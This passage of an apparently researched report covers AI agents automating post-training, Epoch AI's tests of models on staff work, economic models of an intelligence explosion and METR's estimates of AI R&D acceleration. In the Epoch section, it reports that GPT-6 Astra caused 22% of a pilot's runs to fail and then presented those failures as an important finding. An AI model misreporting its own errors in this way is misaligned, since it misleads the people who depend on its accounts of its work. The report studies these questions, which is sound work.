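| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

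The agents' model matched the instruct release on average, and the small differences in both averages could be due to chance. The gains on the hidden tests are good evidence that the agents had not merely fitted the development tests. In March the best agent on PostTrainBench had come less than halfway to the official models, but Athanor's agents had about 300 times as much GPU time, so better agents explain only part of the improvement.

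The comparison partly favours the agents. They trained their model for six known abilities, while Alibaba's release has to serve all kinds of users. They also trained on examples from the household game. Because their model writes out its reasoning before it answers, Alibaba's reasoning release is also a natural comparison, and it scored almost 15 points higher. Running the starter code with its default settings, without any research, had already raised the development score from 16.1 to 36.4, about two fifths of the total gain.

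### What the four agents did with their time

The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was for GPUs at rental prices and the rest for running the agents. It reached a development score of about 60 after $2,400 had been spent, and the last six points cost another $8,000.

The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish and about 9% working. By Amdahl's law, even agents that worked infinitely fast would have made the campaign at most 1.1 times as fast, although choosing better experiments might have helped more.

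For the first 15.8 hours, the agents looked at each other's files but exchanged no models. Then the person running the campaign told them that only the team's best model would count, which their instructions had left out. One agent fetched a teammate's model within a minute. After hour 21, every new record combined the work of several agents. In the MLE-bench experiments with Malena, communicating agents had done worse than one alone, but those agents had to share a single machine. Zhou and colleagues ran no campaign without sharing, so it is unknown how much the teamwork added.

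The agents handled noisy scores well, correcting for inflated results without being told to. They noticed that the best result from a single evaluation tended to be too high, and re-tested 23 of their best models. The first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases, though the average difference across all 23 was only 0.4 points. Inflated validation scores of this kind have been a problem for automated searches since Auto-WEKA.

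The four agents were weaker at exploring. Within the first hour, all of them chose the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public examples in their first training sets. None compared it with another source under equal conditions. Identical agents tend to have the same ideas, so using four did not make the exploration four times as broad. On the second day, one agent noticed the reliance on this dataset and trained a new model on different data. That model scored about 55, compared with about 62 for the team's best at the time, and the agent gave up on it after one round of experiments.

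Unlike the agents that Lim and colleagues studied, Athanor's agents changed their training method as they worked. They had a newer language model, ten times as many hours, starter code for several methods and teammates to learn from, and the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference. They were just as unlikely as the other agents to change their choice of data.

The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in the data were correct. They did remove 1,093 examples that the scoring program could not mark, and they repaired a faulty duplicate filter. One agent suspected that some answers were wrong and planned a filter for them, but never ran it.

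All four stages used known methods, and the agents contributed by combining them and fixing problems such as the loops. Despite the ban on outside models, the result drew indirectly on stronger ones, because the agents' main dataset contained reasoning that a stronger model had written and Alibaba had trained its small Qwen models on the output of its larger ones. The result comes from one campaign with one base model.

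Agents with less freedom have achieved much less. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming over five rounds. The agents could choose the data and a few settings, but they could only fine-tune the models, on at most 40,000 examples per round. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the average score on hidden tests by only 2.3 points. When it trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the model got better at programming but worse at mathematics. In seven of nine combinations of agent and base model, the best model came from a round before the last.

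### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In all of these experiments, the agents could measure their progress against a score that people had defined, but much of a researcher's work has no such score. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do. The October 2026 round, reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

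*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Someone still has to find and correct the mistakes, so meeting 65% of the requirements does not amount to doing 65% of the work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

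Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the staff's standard. The staff had removed one task, making basic charts, from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and they now partly automate it.

Athanor's agents traced low scores to repetition loops, a flaw much like GPT-6 Astra's. They had a score to improve and could test their explanation, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to decide for itself whether a surprising result was a discovery or a mistake. The models and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the agents' success came from having a reliable score.

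### From four billion weights to the largest models

The leading companies could afford to run a similar campaign on their own models, which are far larger than Athanor's. If the cost of each experiment rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same campaign on a model with 400 billion weights would cost about $1.1 million in GPU time. However, finishing in the same four days would require 100 times as many GPUs, and companies also post-train their best models for far longer than Athanor's agents did.

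Pretraining, the initial training on text, is a harder case, because agents would have to rely on experiments with small models, as human researchers do with scaling laws and μP. Improvements found in short runs may not carry over to longer ones. In Auto-Research Arena, all six winning programs fell behind the original in hour-long runs, which were six times as long as those in the search. The largest training runs exceed the length of the search runs by a much larger factor. The learning-rate schedule was a known and avoidable cause of the reversal, so agents that tested their discoveries in runs of several lengths might do better.

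AlphaEvolve's improvement carried over to the largest scale because it made a calculation faster without changing what the model learned. Agents can already help with the largest models when engineers can measure an improvement separately from the full training run, as they can with faster routines.

Athanor's first stage would be the hardest to repeat at the frontier, because a company building the world's strongest model has no stronger model whose answers it can copy. The later stages, which raised the score from 49.7 to 66.1, used the models' own answers and could work without a stronger model. But they began with a model that had already been trained on a stronger model's answers, and no one has yet shown how far the agents would have got without that training.

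## From automated tasks to faster progress: the argument and the models, 1965 to 2026

Athanor's agents ran on a large language model and trained a much smaller one. If agents could also improve models as capable as the one they run on, each generation of AI could help to build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019). Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

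The conclusion depends on how long each step takes. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the first ten take about two years in total, and so do the first thousand. If each design takes twice as long as the last, because the work gets harder faster than the designers improve, ten generations take 1,023 years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even machines that could do all AI research might not cause one, because new ideas could become harder to find, or progress could be limited by something that better machines do not supply.

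### One machine or many automated tasks

Many later writers pictured the explosion as a single AI agent rewriting itself. Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the more direct route was for software to take over the work of AI researchers one task at a time. He reasoned that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, they can automate AI research too, and each automated task speeds up the rest. The process had already begun with AutoML's searches for hyperparameters, training rules and network cells. People still had to define the search spaces, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time, but even a narrow search could help them test their own ideas much faster.

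Drexler saw no natural role for a self-rewriting agent in this process. In his view, AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, and none of them requires an agent that can do everything. Combining them all in one agent would make the agent harder to build but no more useful. A translation program, for example, does not need to know how to build translation programs. A separate development process can collect data from all the copies in use, produce an improved version and test it before release. Drexler thought this separation would make AI development easier to control, but not necessarily slower.

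Developments since 2019 partly support Drexler. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of later Gemini models, and Athanor's agents trained a separate model. In both cases, the improvement took place outside the system that did the work. But the tools are less specialised than Drexler's account suggests, because general coding agents can now match software built for machine-learning work.

Researchers who expect AI to speed up AI research also disagree about how suddenly this will happen. Some compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, which has a threshold. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, ten improvements lead to five more, then to two or three, and the process ends after about 20 in total. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without further human effort. On this view, early AI systems can improve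 only some parts of their own design and soon run out of easy gains. A single innovation could then push k above 1 while people are still doing most of the research, and earlier trends would give little warning. Supporters also make an argument from human evolution that does not require AI to improve itself. People developed all the sciences within a few centuries and chimpanzees developed none, so a small difference in brains may have a very large effect.

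The opposing view is that improving AI is work like any other, and that AI will learn it at about the same time as other skilled work. AI will automate some parts of research while people still contribute to others, and companies will copy each other's improvements. On this view, k may pass 1 long before anything dramatic happens, because each round still takes a long time. Progress would then speed up over years, and people could see it coming in the trends. Coding agents have developed this way so far. At first they wrote mediocre code, in the same programming languages people use, and they gradually improved. A sudden jump could still come later.

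Economic models make the gradual view precise enough to test. They also contain a threshold much like k = 1, but crossing it does not necessarily cause a sudden jump.

### Labour, compute and the elasticity of substitution

In the models, research depends on two inputs, labour (L) and compute for experiments (K). Labour is the thinking that people or AI systems do. If AI increases labour tenfold while the number of chips stays the same, researchers can partly make up for the lack of extra chips by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. But they still have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Athanor's agents, for example, spent most of their time waiting for jobs to finish.

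An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity in response to a 1% change in another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. A high σ means that labour and compute are good substitutes, and a σ of zero means that neither can replace the other.

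Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort, F:

F = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, p is zero and economists use the limit of this formula, the Cobb-Douglas function F = K^γ · L^(1 − γ).

With equal weights, ten times the labour gives √10, or 3.2, times the output under Cobb-Douglas. If σ is 0.5, p is −1, and the formula becomes

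F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the output. Unlimited labour gives only 1/0.5, or twice the output, because the compute term stays the same. This is Amdahl's law, with labour as the step that gets faster. The table shows how much output rises for other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
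|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A compute bottleneck therefore does not rule out a large acceleration. The ceiling depends heavily on whether the elasticity is closer to 0.8 or to 0.5.

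### When growth in AI labour outruns diminishing returns

Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and can find each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

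To include this effect, let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. Leaving compute limits aside for now, the usual model is

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

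The reply to this objection is that the number of researchers would not stay fixed if AI did all the research. If AI systems became twice as efficient to run, the same chips could run twice as many of them. L would then grow in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is twice as much labour, and by 2^(−β), because ideas have become harder to find. The growth rate rises only if the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is greater than 1. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, AI systems go on improving each other, but more and more slowly.

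*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

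This is the threshold from the earlier debate, but crossing it causes no sudden jump, because if r were only slightly above 1, each doubling would take just slightly less time than the last.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The formula also fails if it runs for too long, because the ever-shorter doublings in the example add up to only about 19 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Real research has steps that extra workers cannot speed up, such as a large training run, which can take three months or more. Developers could save time, though, by improving an existing model through post-training. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

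### Estimates of the returns to research

When progress has been steady for some time, the two effects must have balanced, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. An r of 2 means each doubling of research input has produced two doublings of efficiency.

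In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields, measuring research input by the number of published papers. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Tadepalli compares these figures with a new estimate and with Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess.

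| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend both above and below 1. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards acceleration but does not rule out the opposite.

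The data behind these figures are also poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, first developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. In a second calculation, they measured research input by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending. This gave an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate they got for language models by counting papers.

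The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Most track the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training leads to more capable AI researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many average researchers one excellent researcher is worth. If it is many, the true r could be higher than estimated. It could also be higher because the estimates leave out improvements in post-training.

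Forethought's simulation is another reason to be cautious about the headline speed-ups. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute, and it holds compute constant. Software progress would then have to be twice as fast just to keep overall AI progress at its former pace.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration

The condition r > 1 assumes that a growing AI workforce never runs short of compute for experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas with fixed compute, research effort grows only as L^(1 − γ), so the condition becomes

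(1 − γ) · r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, and they use this share as γ. In that case r would have to exceed 3. Their estimate of r for language models falls from 1.89 to an effective 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1. This is a serious problem for the optimistic calculations, including the 17-month example, which uses the same estimates without the correction.

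If σ is below 1, the condition is stricter. Extra labour eventually stops adding to research output, so progress can accelerate permanently only if ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Progress could still accelerate temporarily, until research output neared its ceiling.

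To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this basis, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which is high enough for AI labour to make up for limited compute.

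But experiments also became larger as the leading models grew, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

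Neither figure is reliable. Both come from 27 yearly observations, with many of the wages estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change their elasticities, but a ratio that varied over time could make the second badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices a different way as a check, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

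The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms ease the compute shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments. If experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms do not ease the shortage, because companies will also use them to train stronger models, and the experiments will have to grow to match.

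The evidence so far supports both sides. Scaling laws and μP let developers use small models to make decisions about models more than a hundred times as large. But in Auto-Research Arena, the programs that won in ten-minute runs fell behind the original program in hour-long runs. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

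Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a related problem, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss. In pretraining, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 at small scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones. Some apparent progress in software therefore happened only because compute was also growing.

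Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either A or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute of 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. The effect on r could be large. Tadepalli estimates that research input grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms gives an r of 1.07 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 0.47 if it grows 1.5-fold. The comparison is rough because progress on today's large models might continue for some time after compute stopped growing. But it shows that estimates of r from years of rapid growth in compute may be too high for a period without such growth.

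In practice, compute would probably not stay fixed, because more capable AI would bring in more revenue, which companies could spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger model, where it makes acceleration easier. However, building chip factories and data centres takes much longer than changing software.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training open language models, doubts that AI companies would give much of their scarce compute to automated researchers. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he also argues that research depends less on optimising a score than on studying data and following hunches. In one of his projects, a small set of synthetic examples for instruction-following also improved a model's mathematics, which nobody had intended. Athanor's agents give this view some support, because they were better at raising scores than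 at questioning their data, though they still achieved a good result.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The models above assume that AI does all of researchers' work. If people still have to do some of it, their part could limit how much research speeds up, as Amdahl's law implies. The reply is that people can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If those tasks make up 10% of the work, ten times as many people can work on each of them, so research can be up to ten times as fast even when no task can substitute for another. If the share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times. Research can therefore keep accelerating as long as AI keeps taking over more of the human tasks quickly enough.

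Tadepalli uses a model of this kind to work out how quickly AI has to improve. Both its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, meaning the amount of work it does per unit of compute, must grow fast enough. If only efficiency grew, the tasks left to people would hold up the work, and if only capability grew, the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

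Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold. The r for efficiency is only 1.07.

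Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both values of r were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The most uncertain input was the rate at which efficiency has been improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

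The result for capability is probably less secure than a value of 3.45 makes it look. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks are typical of AI research. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, models did worse on tasks that required judgement, which suggests that whether AI can do a task depends on more than its length. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the previous objection still applies to the 49%.

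If AI can speed up only some kinds of improvement, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only by about half, and the spurt ends unless AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements also have natural limits, such as a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. Spurts are most likely where results are easy to check, as with the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini. AI could also become much better at such work while improving more slowly at tasks that are harder to measure.

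Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI was already capable enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating, that gain must at least double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point.

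The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over that period, the gain would be only about 9% per point. The factor of four comes from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much Claude helped them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

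## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Economists can model what would happen if AI did all of researchers' work, but only measurements can show how much AI speeds up their work today. A trial that METR ran in early 2025 showed that the obvious method, asking the researchers, can give very wrong answers.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and most of the tasks would take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Otherwise, the programmers would have used AI mainly where they expected it to help, making a comparison of tasks with and without AI misleading. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant,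 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers knew their own code extremely well, so the assistant helped them little, and they spent time checking and correcting its suggestions.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Among programmers who had taken part in the first one, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits the reduction was only 4%, and that interval also included zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit. In February 2026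 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that this trial design could no longer measure by how much.

The first trial's slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to programmers working on code they knew well. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' own estimates and METR's measurements is probably the more lasting result, because AI companies rely partly on the same kind of self-report.

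### Staff surveys and lines of code

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review that May agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

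In a later survey, Anthropic employees estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. This estimate met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. Just before the model was announced, *My picture of the present in AI* gave a much lower outside estimate. It put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

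Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff produced, and Thomas Kwa of METR argued that coding agents had therefore plausibly more than doubled researchers' output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights for code and everything else, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have stopped at twice as much code, because spending all their time on the other work would only have doubled it. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before. One commenter objected that easier coding may let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more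 often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

All of these figures concern the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers' own work. A company could have a large labour uplift and still improve its models only slightly faster, if most of the extra work led nowhere or had to wait for computing time. Measuring the progress speed-up, the factor by which the models improve faster, requires data on the models.

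### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public study of the progress speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees to the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

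The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An average of raw benchmark scores would not work for this purpose, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers keep replacing them. The index instead gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results. The usual formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

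score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 165 would score 82%. Models tested on different benchmarks can therefore share one scale, as long as the benchmarks overlap.

METR fitted one line to Anthropic's best models from before October 2025 and a steeper line to those since then. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier line rises by about 15. In the example, a year of progress at the old rate takes a model from 50% to about 82%, and a year at the new rate takes it to about 95%.

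| METR's estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider largely because the index has no natural unit. Nobody can check directly whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150, so the answer depends on the analyst's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

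Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which, like those in benchmarks, have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Much of a researcher's work isn't well specified, and when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models did worst on tasks that required judgement. Progress could therefore have sped up less on other kinds of work.

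### What METR could not publish

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main reason by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

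Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. METR could say which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers also cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding significant, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis behind it was redacted.

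The published benchmark data are good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but not that it doubled. The claim that AI caused most of the increase is based on METR's judgement, and other explanations are worth considering.

### More compute, benchmark tuning or a new training method

The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic had more compute, which it could certainly afford. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It was more confident of this than of how much AI had contributed, though outsiders cannot see the compute figures.

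A single unusually large model could also look like a change in the trend. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its Opus models. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make this unlikely, because their progress remains steep after the jump. But a smaller jump combined with a moderate acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well.

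Developers can also raise an index by training their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. METR gave two possible explanations for its lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would hide some of its progress.

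The most serious alternative explanation is a change in training method, because such a change has produced a similar acceleration before. In late 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, which roughly coincides with the rise of these reasoning models. Coding agents were far too weak at the time to have caused that acceleration.

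The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated this trend by company and found that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. Each company seems to have sped up only once, by a factor of about two, whereas a second doubling from coding agents would have the best models now improving four times as fast as before 2024. On this reading, METR measured the effect of reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

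A new training method at Anthropic would also explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers, some of which had sped up earlier. This fits METR's own view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR would have to reply that AI has kept progress fast since then, when the gains from a new method would have started to run out. Its reasons for believing this are redacted. If a new method was the cause, Anthropic's progress should stay at the new rate or slow down, but if better AI is making research faster, progress should speed up again as the models improve.

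A change of method can also help with some tasks more than others. Epoch AI separately looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. This is another reason to apply METR's result only to well-specified tasks.

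### OpenAI's pretraining record

Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it cannot explain an acceleration in pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data that seem to show such an acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that all AI companies report how well their base models predict text, as a common basis for safety standards. It also gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of training.

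The measure is log-perplexity, which is based on the probability the model gave to each next token (a word or part of one), as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). It has the same formula as the log loss in the KKBOX competition, so lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
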